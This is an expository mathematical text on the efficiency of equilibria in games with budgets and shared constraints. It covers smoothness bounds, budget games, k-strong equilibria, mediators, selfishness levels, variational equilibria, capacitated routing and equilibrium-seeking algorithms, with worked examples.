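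Players can approach this kind of equilibrium without a mediator. Suppose they play the same game for many rounds. A player's regret is the average amount per round by which its best fixed action would have beaten what it actually did. Simple learning rules drive regret towards zero whatever the others do. If player $n$ has regret $R_n$, averaging the chain over the rounds gives

$$\text{average welfare} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda W(a^*) - \sum_n R_n}{1+\mu} .$$

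With $\lambda = \mu = 1$ and ten players who each have a regret of 1 per cent of the optimal welfare, average efficiency is at least 0.45, compared with 0.5 at zero regret. This guarantee holds even if play cycles for ever.

### Valid utility games

Vetta introduced the best-known class of games with a constant bound in 2002. In a valid utility game, each player picks a set of items, such as sites for its shops, and welfare $V$ depends only on the combined set that the players pick. Vetta's result requires four things:

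- Adding items never lowers welfare.
- Returns diminish: an item adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set that it contains. Mathematicians call such a function submodular.
- Each player's payoff is at least its marginal contribution, the amount by which welfare would fall if that player picked nothing.
- The payoffs add up to no more than the welfare.

These games are smooth with $\lambda = \mu = 1$. To prove it, start from the current choices $a$ and add the players' optimal choices one player at a time. Let $Z_n$ be the set that contains all of $a$ together with $a_1^*, \dots, a_n^*$, so that $Z_0$ is just $a$. Then

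$$\sum_n u_n(a_n^*, a_{-n}) \;\ge\; \sum_n \big[V(a_n^* \cup a_{-n}) - V(a_{-n})\big] \;\ge\; \sum_n \big[V(Z_n) - V(Z_{n-1})\big] \;\ge\; W(a^*) - W(a).$$

The first step uses the marginal-contribution condition. The second uses diminishing returns, because $a_n^*$ adds at least as much to the others' current choices as it adds to the larger set $Z_{n-1}$. The sum then telescopes to $V(Z_N) - V(Z_0)$. Since $Z_N$ contains the whole optimum and adding items never lowers $V$, $V(Z_N)$ is at least $W(a^*)$. Every equilibrium therefore has an efficiency of at least 1/2, and some games in the class attain this bound.

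The second step can fail without diminishing returns. For example, if each player controls one of two items that are valuable only together, neither gains by adding its item while the other's is missing.

The earlier examples fail other conditions. In the linear public good, each unit given is worth $mN$ to the group but only $m$ to the giver, so a player's payoff can be less than its marginal contribution. In the server game with identical users and $\beta = 1$, each user gets at least its marginal contribution and returns diminish, but total welfare falls as traffic rises beyond half of capacity. Efficiency can be close to zero in both games.

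### Budget games

Drees, Riechers and Skopalik (2014), in *Budget-restricted utility games with ordered strategic decisions*, study games in which the budgets belong to the resources. Resource $r$ has a budget $b_r$, which could be a server's computing capacity or a customer's spending money. A player chooses among a finite number of options, each of which places a fixed demand on each resource. If the total demand on a resource is within its budget, every player gets what it asked for. Otherwise the resource divides its budget in proportion to demand, so a player that asks for $x_n^r$ gets

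$$\min\left(x_n^r,\; \frac{x_n^r}{\sum_j x_j^r}\, b_r\right).$$

Welfare is the total amount of budget that the players collect. Drees's thesis, *Existence and Properties of Pure Nash Equilibria in Budget Games* (2016), proves that this total never falls as players add demands, and that added demands have diminishing returns. A player's share of a crowded resource is at least what its demand adds to the resource's total use. The conditions for a valid utility game therefore hold, and the bound of 1/2 follows.

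The bound is nearly exact. In one game with ten players, nine can each either take slightly less than 0.1 from a resource that nobody else wants or demand all of a second resource, which has a budget of 1. The tenth can only demand all of the second resource. If all ten demand the second resource, each gets 0.1, so none of the nine gains by switching, and the total is 1. If the nine used the first resource instead, the total would be almost 1.9, so efficiency is about 0.53. Efficiency approaches 1/2 as the number of players grows.

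A budget game may have no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. An example in Drees has two players and four resources, each resource with a budget of 1. Each player has two options, and each option demands 1 from one resource and 0.5 from another. In all four combinations, the players overlap on exactly one resource, where one demands 1 and gets 2/3 while the other demands 0.5 and gets 1/3. Including what they get from their other resources, the first player has 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6 and the second has 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. The player with 7/6 can always get 4/3 by changing its option, which leaves the other with 7/6 and the same reason to change. The players therefore never settle, although every combination is optimal, with a total of 5/2.

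Drees and colleagues prove that deciding whether a budget game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does this quickly for all large games. The smoothness bound applies whether or not a pure equilibrium exists, because it also covers equilibria in which players randomise, and every finite game has at least one of these. Finding the cooperative optimum is also NP-hard. For games in which players can swap resources one at a time, a greedy algorithm run by a central planner guarantees a fraction $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the optimum, and no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. The guarantee for selfish players, half the optimum, is not far below that.

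A different division rule restores equilibrium. In an ordered budget game, resources serve demands in order of arrival, and a player that switches goes to the back of the queue for its new demands. It can take only what is left, so its move never reduces anyone else's payoff. Every move that benefits the mover therefore raises total welfare by at least as much, and because there are finitely many outcomes, a sequence of such moves must end at an equilibrium. The cooperative optimum is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. If players enter one at a time and each chooses its best available option, they reach an equilibrium in as many steps as there are players. From a bad starting point, however, the number of moves can grow exponentially.

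The price of anarchy in the ordered game is at least 1/2. If each player in turn switched to its demand at the optimum while the others kept their current demands, the amounts they collected from each resource would add up to at least its use at the optimum minus its current use. Summed over resources, this lower bound is again $W(a^*) - W(a)$. The ratio can come close to 1/2. Suppose player 1 can use either resource A, which has a budget of 100, or resource B, which has a budget of 99, while player 2 can use only A and wants all of it. If player 1 arrives first, it takes all 100 from A because B would give it only 99. Player 2 gets nothing, so the total is 100, when 199 was possible.

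The guarantee weakens gradually if players are only roughly at an equilibrium. Drees proves that if no player can multiply its payoff by more than $\alpha$ by switching strategy, efficiency in the proportional game is at least $1/(1+\alpha)$. If players ignore gains of 10 per cent or less, for example, efficiency is at least 0.476.

### Where budgets break the proof

In a budget game, players may demand more than a resource has, and the division rule reduces their shares to fit. Each player's options therefore remain available whatever the others demand. The smoothness argument relies on this because it compares the equilibrium with $N$ hybrid outcomes $(a_n^*, a_{-n})$ that may never occur.

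Private budgets do not invalidate a bound if the optimum has to respect the same budgets and the proof uses only the deviations $a_n^*$, because each player's part of the optimum then fits its budget whatever the others do. Market sharing games, which Drees treats as a special case of budget games, are an example. Each player has a budget for entering markets, each market has an entry cost, and the players in a market split its fixed profit equally.

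Auctions are harder to analyze because the bid that wins a good at the optimum may lose against the bids at equilibrium. Roughgarden reviews a proof for bidders who bid on several goods at once, where the highest bidder for each good wins it and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder's value for a bundle has diminishing returns, and a bidder's bids on any bundle cannot total more than the bidder's value for it. The proof lists the goods a bidder would win at the optimum and has the bidder bid on each good the value it adds to those earlier in the list. These bids respect the limit, and the resulting bound is 1/2.

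A budget limit can rule out such bids. Suppose bidder 1 values a single good at 10 but has only 1 to spend, while bidder 2 values it at 2 and can pay that much. In one equilibrium, bidder 2 bids 2 and wins because bidder 1 cannot afford to bid more. Efficiency is 0.2, and it falls towards zero as bidder 1's value rises. Some researchers therefore use welfare measures that account for budgets.

A shared budget causes a more basic problem, because the hybrid outcome may be infeasible. In Facchinei and Kanzow's game, player 1 has 0.75 at the optimum and player 2 has 0.25. At the equilibrium where they hold 0.6 and 0.4, player 1 cannot move to 0.75, since that would bring the total to 1.15. The equilibrium condition compares only feasible actions, so it does not cover this move, and the second step of the proof fails. Efficiency under a shared budget can be zero.

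The argument still fails if overuse is allowed but given a ruinous payoff. Roughgarden describes the same obstacle in games where players build links and everyone bears an infinite cost if the network is disconnected. Combining some players' links from one connected network with the other players' links from another may produce a disconnected network, so no finite $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy the condition. Researchers have bounded the efficiency of pure equilibria in these games by choosing each player's deviation based on the others' strategies, but such bounds don't automatically extend to players who are still learning.

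### Groups that deviate together

A guarantee of 1/2 allows equilibria with only half the optimal total, where no player can raise the total by moving alone. Suppose player 1 can cover site A or site B, each worth 1, and player 2 can cover A or a worthless site C. Both want to maximise the total value covered. If player 1 covers A and player 2 covers C, the total is 1, and it stays 1 if only player 1 moves to B or only player 2 moves to A. If both moved, the total would be 2.

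*Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) measures how much such joint moves help. A $k$-strong equilibrium is a joint action that no group of up to $k$ players can improve on by changing its actions together. The $k$-strong price of anarchy is the efficiency of the worst such equilibrium. It equals the ordinary price of anarchy at $k = 1$ and 1 at $k = N$. It never falls as $k$ rises, because raising $k$ can remove equilibria but not add them. All players in these games maximise $W$, so the optimum is always a $k$-strong equilibrium. When players have separate payoffs, a $k$-strong equilibrium may not exist.

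The proof adapts the smoothness argument by averaging the welfare that results when each group of $k$ players moves to its part of the optimum, instead of adding up single deviations. For games in which welfare depends on how many players use each resource, Ferguson and colleagues compute the exact worst case with a linear program whose number of constraints grows only as $N^3$.

In covering games, where a site counts once however many players cover it, the answer follows from a short calculation. Pick a group of $k$ players at random and move it to its part of the optimum. A site that is covered only at the optimum becomes covered with a probability of at least $k/N$. A site that is covered both now and at the optimum becomes uncovered only if the group includes everyone who covers it now and nobody who would cover it at the optimum, which has a probability of at most $\frac{k}{N}\cdot\frac{N-k}{N-1}$.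 A site covered only now is lost with a probability of at most $k/N$. At a $k$-strong equilibrium the expected gain cannot exceed the expected loss. Write $O$, $B$ and $E$ for the total value of sites covered only at the optimum, in both outcomes and only at the equilibrium. Then

$$O \le \frac{N-k}{N-1}\,B + E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{B+E}{B+O} \ge \frac{N-1}{2N-1-k}.$$

The linear program gives the same value, so the bound is exact. For 20 players it is:

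| Largest group that can move together | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed efficiency | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1 |

Letting small groups of players move together barely improves the guarantee. It doesn't reach 0.66 until groups can include half of the players. With 20 players, there are 184,756 different groups of ten, each with at least 1,024 joint actions if every player has at least two options. These guarantees are for the worst case, and pairs could do much better in a typical game.

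### Mediators and private information

So far the players have known the game. In a Bayesian game, each player knows its own type, which is private information such as which tasks it can do, but knows only the probabilities of the others' types. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) shows that suitable smoothness bounds carry over to equilibria of such games if the types are independent, but that no general extension exists if they are correlated.

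Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, studies Bayesian versions of valid utility games in which a mediator may recommend actions. He compares each equilibrium with the optimum that a planner who knows every player's type would choose. Even fully cooperative players can fall short of this optimum if each must act on their own type alone. His example amounts to $N$ volunteers and $N$ tasks, where each volunteer can do a small random selection of the tasks. A planner who sees every selection can almost always match every task to a different volunteer. If the volunteers choose separately, several pick the same task, and only about 63 per cent of the tasks get done when $N$ is large. Separate choices can always achieve at least this fraction, $1 - 1/e$, of the optimum when types are independent, but the fraction can fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ when types are correlated.

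A mediator that collects the players' types can close this gap, but it also creates new equilibria, which may be worse. Fujii obtains the following guarantees for independent types. The best-equilibrium column applies to basic utility games, in which each player's payoff equals its marginal contribution.

| Information behind the recommendations | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
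| No mediator | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Types as the players report them | 0.5 | At most 0.8 |
| True types, known or verified by the mediator | Between 0.32 and 0.44 | 1 |

Players who report their own types to a mediator can deviate by lying or by ignoring its recommendation. If the mediator already knows the types, players can deviate only by ignoring the recommendation, so more outcomes count as equilibria, including the optimum and some outcomes below the usual guarantee of one half. If types are correlated, the worst-case guarantee falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ in all three cases, but a mediator that knows the types can still reach the optimum in a basic utility game.

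### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level measures how far the players' interests are from supporting the optimum, whereas efficiency measures how much the players lose. If $\alpha W(a)$ is added to every player's payoff, each player also cares about total welfare with weight $\alpha$. The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha \ge 0$ at which some cooperative optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium (strictly, the infimum of such values), and it is infinite if no $\alpha$ is enough.

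In the linear public good, giving one more unit changes a player's modified payoff by $(m-1) + \alpha(mN-1)$. The player is willing to give once this is no longer negative, so the selfishness level is

$$\frac{1-m}{mN-1}.$$

It often moves in the opposite direction from the loss of efficiency:

| Players | Return $m$ per unit given | Efficiency | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
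| 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

In the last game, a tiny concern for the group would make everyone give. In the first and third games, the organiser doubles the contributions, and the selfishness level is higher in the larger group. Apt and Schäfer note that experimental economists have likewise found that people free-ride more in larger groups and less when the organiser's multiplier is higher.

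More generally, the selfishness level depends on the ratio between what a player gains by leaving the optimum and what the group loses as a result. Adding the same constant to everyone's payoff does not change this ratio.

The ratio can be unbounded even when the equilibrium loses little welfare. With two identical users, the server game has an efficiency of 0.89. If one user raises their rate slightly from the optimum, their gain is proportional to the increase, while the loss in total welfare is proportional to the increase squared. For any finite $\alpha$, a small enough increase makes the gain exceed $\alpha$ times the loss, so the selfishness level is infinite. Apt and Schäfer find the same for the tragedy of the commons and for Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce.

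A selfishness level of 0 doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. The channel game has a selfishness level of 0 because one of its equilibria is optimal, but its price of anarchy is 0.

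## One budget shared by all players

The smoothness argument fails when all players draw on one budget and no division rule scales their demands down to fit it. One can instead study the equilibria through the players' shadow prices for the budget.

### Separate shadow prices and a common one

Kulkarni studies players who take amounts $x_n \ge 0$ from a shared budget $C$. Each player's payoff always rises with its own amount, at a rate that never increases. At a generalised Nash equilibrium, each player has a shadow price $\lambda_n \ge 0$ with

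$$\frac{\partial u_n}{\partial x_n} \le \lambda_n , \quad \text{with equality if } x_n > 0,$$

and $\lambda_n = 0$ if some capacity is unused. A variational equilibrium satisfies the same conditions with a single $\lambda$ for all players.

In Facchinei and Kanzow's game, two players want 1.5 units in total but share a budget of 1. At the split $(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$, player 1's shadow price is $2(1-\alpha)$ and player 2's is $2\alpha - 1$. If player 1 has 0.6, the shadow prices are 0.8 and 0.2. They are equal, at 0.5, only when player 1 has 0.75, so $(0.75, 0.25)$ is the only variational equilibrium.

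The name comes from an equivalent condition, a variational inequality. A joint action $x$ is a variational equilibrium exactly when

$$\sum_{n} \frac{\partial u_n}{\partial x_n}(x)\,(y_n - x_n) \le 0 \quad \text{for every joint action } y \text{ that fits the budget.}$$

Unlike the usual equilibrium condition, this inequality also covers transfers between players. At the split of 0.6 and 0.4, moving 0.1 from player 2 to player 1 makes the sum $0.08 - 0.02 = 0.06$, so the split is not a variational equilibrium.

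In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965), Rosen proved that an equilibrium exists when each payoff is concave in the player's own action and the feasible joint actions form a convex, closed and bounded set. Kulkarni notes that the proof covers variational equilibria too. Rosen also proved that the equilibrium is unique under a stricter form of concavity, once the ratios between the players' shadow prices $\lambda_n$ are fixed. Giving each player a weight $r_n$ and requiring $r_n\lambda_n$ to be the same for everyone fixes these ratios. Facchinei and Kanzow's game has infinitely many equilibria when the ratios are not fixed. Equal weights select the variational equilibrium, while weights of 1 and 4 select the split of 0.6 and 0.4.

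The argument for equal weights assumes that the players are anonymous. Kulkarni and Shanbhag, in *On the variational equilibrium as a refinement of the generalized Nash equilibrium*, treat the shadow prices as prices that an administrator charges for each unit. Suitable prices can support any generalised Nash equilibrium, but unequal prices require the administrator to tell the players apart. If the administrator can't, everyone must be charged the same price, and only the variational equilibria remain. This is a good argument where somebody actually charges a price, but Kulkarni's own setting has no administrator, and there the split of 0.6 and 0.4 is an equilibrium whether or not anyone can identify the players.

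A common price also depends on the units of payoff. *The Limits of "Fairness" of the Variational Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Hall, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) shows that calling the variational equilibrium fair assumes that the players' costs are in comparable units. Tripling player 1's costs in Facchinei and Kanzow's game changes neither that player's preferences nor the set of generalised Nash equilibria. But player 1's shadow price becomes $6(1-\alpha)$, and the variational equilibrium moves in player 1's favour, from $\alpha = 0.75$ to $\alpha = 0.875$.

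### Bad equilibria without coupled payoffs

Let two players share a budget of 1. Player 1 values each unit it holds at 1, player 2 values each unit it holds at 0.01, and neither cares what the other has. Suppose player 2 holds the whole budget. Player 1 cannot take any because none is left, and player 2 would lose by taking less, so this is an equilibrium. Its efficiency is 0.01. Player 1 would be willing to pay player 2 for part of the budget, but the game does not allow payments.

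Every other split of the whole budget is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. At the variational equilibrium, both players have the same Lagrange multiplier on the budget, equal to 1, so player 1 takes everything, player 2 takes nothing, and efficiency is 1. Replacing 0.01 with a small enough number brings the worst efficiency as close to zero as one likes.

All these splits are Pareto optimal, because moving any of the budget lowers the payoff of the player who gives it up. Measuring the loss therefore requires comparing the players' payoffs. If welfare is the product of payoffs, the best split is half and half, and the variational equilibrium gives zero welfare.

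With more than one resource, a shared limit can trap players in an outcome that both dislike. In *Resource Allocation Polytope Games*, Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues (2018) give two players a private budget of 1 each to spend on two sites, and each site can absorb at most 1 in total. Player A earns $M > 1$ per unit at site 1 and 1 per unit at site 2, while player B earns the reverse. If each fills its better site, they earn $2M$ together. If each fills the other's better site, they earn only 2, an efficiency of $1/M$. Both would gain by swapping, but neither can move alone because both sites are full. The better outcome is also an equilibrium. Dhamal and colleagues prove that the price of stability is 1 in all such games, even with coupled payoffs, provided that spending never harms the other player by as much as it benefits the spender.

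In this game, a smaller budget can produce a better outcome. Suppose $M = 10$ and player B's budget falls to 0.99. In the bad outcome, site 1 now has room for 0.01, so player A moves 0.01 there from site 2. This makes room for player B to move to site 2, which makes more room at site 1, and so on until each player spends everything at its better site. The total rises from 2 to 19.9, and this outcome is now the only equilibrium.

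When each payoff depends only on the player's own amount, as in both of these games, the variational equilibrium maximises the sum of payoffs. The slope of total welfare in $x_n$ then equals the slope of $u_n$, so a common shadow price is the condition for an optimum. Kulkarni points out that, for a single resource, this is also the outcome of a competitive market, in which buyers take the price as given. Buyers who recognise that their bids move the price can do worse, as happens with proportional bidding.

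### Coupled payoffs

Coupled payoffs remove this guarantee. In a two-player version of Kulkarni's example, the budget is 1 and the payoffs are

$$u_1 = \varepsilon x_1, \qquad u_2 = 2\varepsilon x_2 + x_1 ,$$

with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Player 2 benefits greatly from what player 1 holds but can choose only its own amount. Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The players' own slopes are 0.01 and 0.02, so at the variational equilibrium the price is 0.02 and player 2 takes everything. Total welfare is 0.02. If player 1 took everything, it would be 1.01. Efficiency is

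$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} = \frac{0.02}{1.01} \approx 0.02,$$

and it falls to zero with $\varepsilon$. Both players would be better off at the optimum, where they get 0.01 and 1 instead of 0 and 0.02.

The optimum is a generalised Nash equilibrium, since player 2 can't use more of the budget and player 1 doesn't want to use less. It is not a variational equilibrium because the players' shadow prices differ: player 1's is 0.01 and player 2's is at least 0.02. Any split of the whole budget is an equilibrium in this game. The variational equilibrium is the worst of these, and its disadvantage is severe. *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2018) remarks that a variational equilibrium does not always have a clear advantage over the others.

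The price of anarchy over Kulkarni's class of games is therefore zero for both kinds of equilibrium. He also reports a best-case efficiency of 1 for both, but this is the efficiency of the best equilibrium in the best game of the class, so it is no guarantee for any particular game.

His examples are linear because a search for the worst case needs to cover only linear games. Replacing each payoff by its tangent at a variational equilibrium keeps the slopes there the same, so the point is still an equilibrium. Total welfare is concave, so its tangent never lies below it. The replacement therefore leaves welfare at the equilibrium unchanged and cannot lower welfare at the optimum, so efficiency cannot rise.

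Kulkarni then identifies payoffs for which every variational equilibrium is efficient. The slope of player $n$'s payoff in its own amount must equal the slope of total welfare, everywhere and for every player. This holds exactly when the sum of the others' payoffs does not depend on $x_n$. Write $\eta_n(x_{-n})$ for that sum. Adding it up over all players counts each payoff $N-1$ times, so

$$u_n(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\eta_j(x_{-j}) \;-\; \eta_n(x_{-n}).$$

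With three players, player 1's use may shift payoff from player 2 to player 3 as long as their total stays the same. With two players, the condition rules out any coupling. Even when the condition holds, a generalised Nash equilibrium can have an efficiency arbitrarily close to zero. The players who value a unit at 1 and 0.01 are an example.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kulkarni's counterexample has payoffs of the form $x_n\, g(\sum_j x_j)$, as does the server game with identical users and $\beta = 1$. Suppose a shared limit also holds the users' total traffic to half the server's capacity. Each user wants to send more until the total reaches the limit, so the total load at every equilibrium is exactly optimal. With ten users, the limit raises efficiency from 0.33 to 1.

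Efficiency has a general lower bound that is useful when the value of a unit doesn't vary too much. Suppose that giving any player one more unit always raises total welfare by at least $\alpha$ and at most $\beta$. Since every player always wants more, every equilibrium uses the whole budget, and Kulkarni shows that its efficiency is at least $\alpha/\beta$. For payoffs of $1 - e^{-x_n}$ and a budget of 1, this bound is 0.37 for any number of players. In the worst equilibrium, one player holds everything, and the actual efficiency is 0.80 with two players and approaches 0.63 as the number of players grows.

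Efficiency can also depend on how welfare counts a loss that all players share. Let two players share a budget of 1, and let each get a payoff of $x_n - X^2/2$, where $x_n$ is the player's own use, $X$ is their total use, and $X^2/2$ is a common delay. Each player gains by using more until $X = 1$. If welfare counts the delay once, as an operator concerned with delay on the link itself might, welfare at equilibrium is 0.5, which is the maximum, so efficiency is 1. If welfare counts the delay for each player, welfare at equilibrium is 0, compared with 0.25 at $X = 0.5$, so efficiency is 0. Kulkarni proves that variational equilibria are efficient when welfare counts the delay once and the payoffs before delay belong to his class.

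### Reserve prices

Kulkarni's remedy for bad equilibria is a reserve price, a toll $\pi$ on every unit taken. Anyone who values a unit at less than $\pi$ takes nothing. For the players who value a unit at 1 and 0.01, a toll of 0.5 stops player 2 from taking any units and leaves one equilibrium, with an efficiency of 1. If there are more players and their payoffs are linear and uncoupled, each unit goes to someone who values it at $\pi$ or more, so efficiency is at least $\pi$ divided by the highest value.

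At least one player's value must exceed the toll, or the resource may go unused and efficiency may fall to zero. Whoever sets the toll therefore needs a fairly accurate estimate of the highest value. If an administrator sets the toll at 90 per cent of an estimate that is 12 per cent too high, the toll exceeds every player's value and all of them drop out.

With diminishing returns and uncoupled payoffs, the best toll is the shadow price at the variational equilibrium. At a toll of 0.5 in Facchinei and Kanzow's game, player 1 chooses 0.75 and player 2 chooses 0.25, so the other equilibria disappear. This remedy fails when payoffs are coupled. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a toll between 0.01 and 0.02 drives out player 1, who should hold the resource, and makes the worst outcome the only equilibrium. A higher toll leaves the resource unused.

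Kulkarni measures welfare before subtracting the toll. This makes sense if the toll is money that somebody receives. But he also allows the toll to be an inconvenience such as delay, which is a real loss. With a toll of 0.5 in the form of delay, player 1 nets only 0.5 from the whole resource, so half of the possible welfare is lost.

### Roads with limited capacity

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, study drivers who share roads with fixed capacities. Each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and takes the quickest route that still has room. In one of their examples, one unit of traffic travels from $s$ to $t$ on these roads:

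| Road | Travel time with traffic $x$ | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ to $v$ | $x$ | ½ |
| $v$ to $t$ | 1 | None |
| $s$ to $w$ | 1 | None |
| $w$ to $t$ | $x$ | ½ |
| $v$ to $w$ | 0 | None |
| $s$ to $t$ directly | $M$ | None |

Suppose half of the traffic goes from $s$ through $v$ and $w$ to $t$, which takes time 1. This fills both limited-capacity roads, so the other drivers must take the direct road. The result is an equilibrium with a total travel time of $(M+1)/2$. At the optimum, which is also an equilibrium, half of the traffic goes through $v$ only and half through $w$ only, for a total of 3/2. The efficiency of the bad equilibrium is therefore $3/(M+1)$, which is 0.1 when $M = 29$ and approaches 0 as $M$ grows.

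The best equilibrium does have one. Finding it directly is difficult because the set of equilibria need not be convex. Correa and colleagues instead consider the flow $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_a \int_0^{f_a} \ell_a(x)\,dx$$

subject to the capacities, where $\ell_a$ is the travel time on road $a$. They name it the BMW equilibrium after Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, who used this minimisation in 1956 for roads without capacities. It satisfies a variational inequality. If travel times stayed as they are under $f$, no other feasible flow would have a lower total.

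This is enough to prove a bound, because the comparison is with a complete feasible flow and avoids the infeasible hybrids that defeat the smoothness argument. Let $\ell_a(x) = q_a x + r_a$, and write $T$ for total travel time. For any feasible flow $x$,

$$T(f) \le \sum_a (q_a f_a + r_a)x_a \le \sum_a (q_a x_a + r_a)x_a + \tfrac14\sum_a q_a f_a^2 \le T(x) + \tfrac14 T(f).$$

The middle step holds because $(x_a - f_a/2)^2$ is never negative. Taking $x$ to be the optimum gives an efficiency of at least 3/4, the same as for roads without capacities. The bound is 0.62 for quadratic travel times and 0.53 for cubic ones. Kulkarni's example has no such bound because player 1's effect on player 2 can be any multiple of player 1's own payoff. On a road with linear travel time, the delay that one more driver causes the others, $q_a f_a$, never exceeds that driver's own travel time.

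A BMW equilibrium is also an ordinary equilibrium of the same network without capacities, if the travel time on each full road is increased by that road's shadow price. The shadow price could represent a toll or the delay from a queue. Correa and colleagues model a queue by adding a delay of $\theta/(c_a - x)$ to each road with capacity $c_a$ and traffic $x$. As $\theta$ shrinks to zero, the equilibrium traffic approaches a BMW equilibrium, which is a reason to expect this kind of equilibrium when congestion builds up gradually.

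The travel times need not approach those of the BMW equilibrium, though. Suppose two units of traffic can use a short road, which takes 1 and has a capacity of 1, or a long road, which takes 2. One unit on each is both the BMW equilibrium and the optimum, with a total time of 3. With queueing delay, drivers fill the short road until it also takes 2. The total is then 4 however small $\theta$ is, while the best total approaches 3 as $\theta$ shrinks. The wait on the short road equals its shadow price and reduces efficiency to 3/4.

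### Computing an equilibrium

In simple games, a coordinator can find the variational equilibrium by adjusting one price. In Facchinei and Kanzow's game, the players ask for $1 - p/2$ and $\tfrac12 - p/2$ at price $p$. Suppose the coordinator starts at zero and raises the price each round by half of the excess demand. The price goes to 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on towards 0.5. Demand exceeds the budget in every round, so the players have to wait for the price to settle before they use anything.

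Finding an equilibrium under a shared budget is harder without a coordinator. Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad (2026) explain the difficulties with the usual methods in *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*. One approach moves every player along the slope of its payoff and then corrects the joint action to fit the shared limits. The correction depends on everyone's actions, and with nonlinear limits it can require solving a separate optimisation problem in every round. Another uses shadow prices, but each player must then keep its own copy of every price and agree on them with its neighbours.

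The paper's own method uses no prices. It adds a penalty for exceeding the shared limits, so each player corrects its action only to meet its private limits. Players exchange estimates of the joint action with their neighbours in a network, and the error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. The proof requires strong monotonicity, which roughly means that each player's incentives respond more to its own action than to the others' actions. This condition also ensures a single variational equilibrium.

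These methods require the feasible joint actions to form a convex set. A limit on a product, such as $x_1 x_2 \le 0.15$, violates this requirement. The points (1, 0.15) and (0.15, 1) are feasible, but the point halfway between them is not. Each player still has an interval of feasible actions once the other's action is fixed. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies limits of this kind, where the feasible set is convex for each player separately but not jointly.

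Existing theorems did not guarantee an equilibrium in all such games. Rosen assumed joint convexity, and Debreu assumed that each player has a feasible action whatever the others do. Both assumptions fail if, for example, two players must choose numbers on the same side of one half, with some margin. If one player chooses exactly one half, the other has no feasible action.

Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium exists if each player can always move in some direction that loosens every binding limit. In their proof, the players make best responses one at a time, because simultaneous responses might together violate the limits. They then show that each connected piece of the feasible region can be shrunk continuously to a point, so a fixed-point theorem applies.

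Their algorithm applies to potential games, in which a single function $\Phi$, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player changes its action alone. Each player replaces its payoff with

$$u_n(x) + \eta \sum_j \log s_j(x),$$

where $s_j$ is the slack in shared limit $j$ and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without bound as the slack approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier. In each round, all players move along the slope of this modified payoff. The step size shrinks with the slack, which keeps every joint action feasible. A player has to know the slope of its own payoff and the value and slope of each shared limit, but it exchanges no messages with the others.

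With $\eta = \varepsilon$, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds are enough for the players to visit at least one joint action from which nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$. In the best comparable result for games without shared limits, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough. A tenfold improvement in precision may therefore take a thousand times as many rounds instead of a hundred. Players also need a starting point strictly inside the limits. Finding one is NP-hard in general, but when the limit is a budget, players can start by using none of it.

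Jordan and Kamgarpour test the method in two simulations. In the larger one, five players each choose how much traffic to send along a fixed path through a network, and two links have shared capacities of 2.7 and 7. All players start at 0.5. The largest gain any player could make by changing only its own traffic falls towards zero, and the traffic never exceeds either capacity.

In the other simulation, two players contribute to a joint task under the limit $x_1x_2 \le 0.15$, and both get

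$$(x_1 + x_2) - a(x_1 - x_2)^2 - b(x_1^2 + x_2^2).$$

The method again stays within the limit and approaches an equilibrium close to it. Convergence alone does not guarantee high welfare, even in this game of common interests. With $a = b = 0.1$, for example, players who start with equal contributions always make equal moves and end up contributing about 0.39 each, which gives each a payoff of about 0.74. Contributions of 1 and 0.15 are also an equilibrium and give each player 0.98. The equal outcome has an efficiency of 0.76.

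### Which equilibrium a procedure reaches

When a shared budget allows many equilibria, the procedure decides how much welfare the players get. For the players who value a unit at 1 and 0.01, the outcomes are:

| Procedure | Player 1's amount | Player 2's amount | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 takes what it wants, then player 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Both take more at the same speed until nothing is left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
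| Player 1 takes what it wants, then player 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Log barrier with $\eta = 0.001$ | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |

The slope of the log barrier, $\eta$ divided by the slack, acts like a per-unit charge that is the same for both players. Even if player 2 starts with 0.98 and player 1 with 0.01, both face a charge of 0.1 per unit. A unit is worth less than that to player 2 and more to player 1, so player 2 reduces its share and player 1 increases its share. A selfish player 2 would ignore the barrier and keep its 0.98, so the procedure needs players who are committed to following it, or a real charge in place of the barrier.

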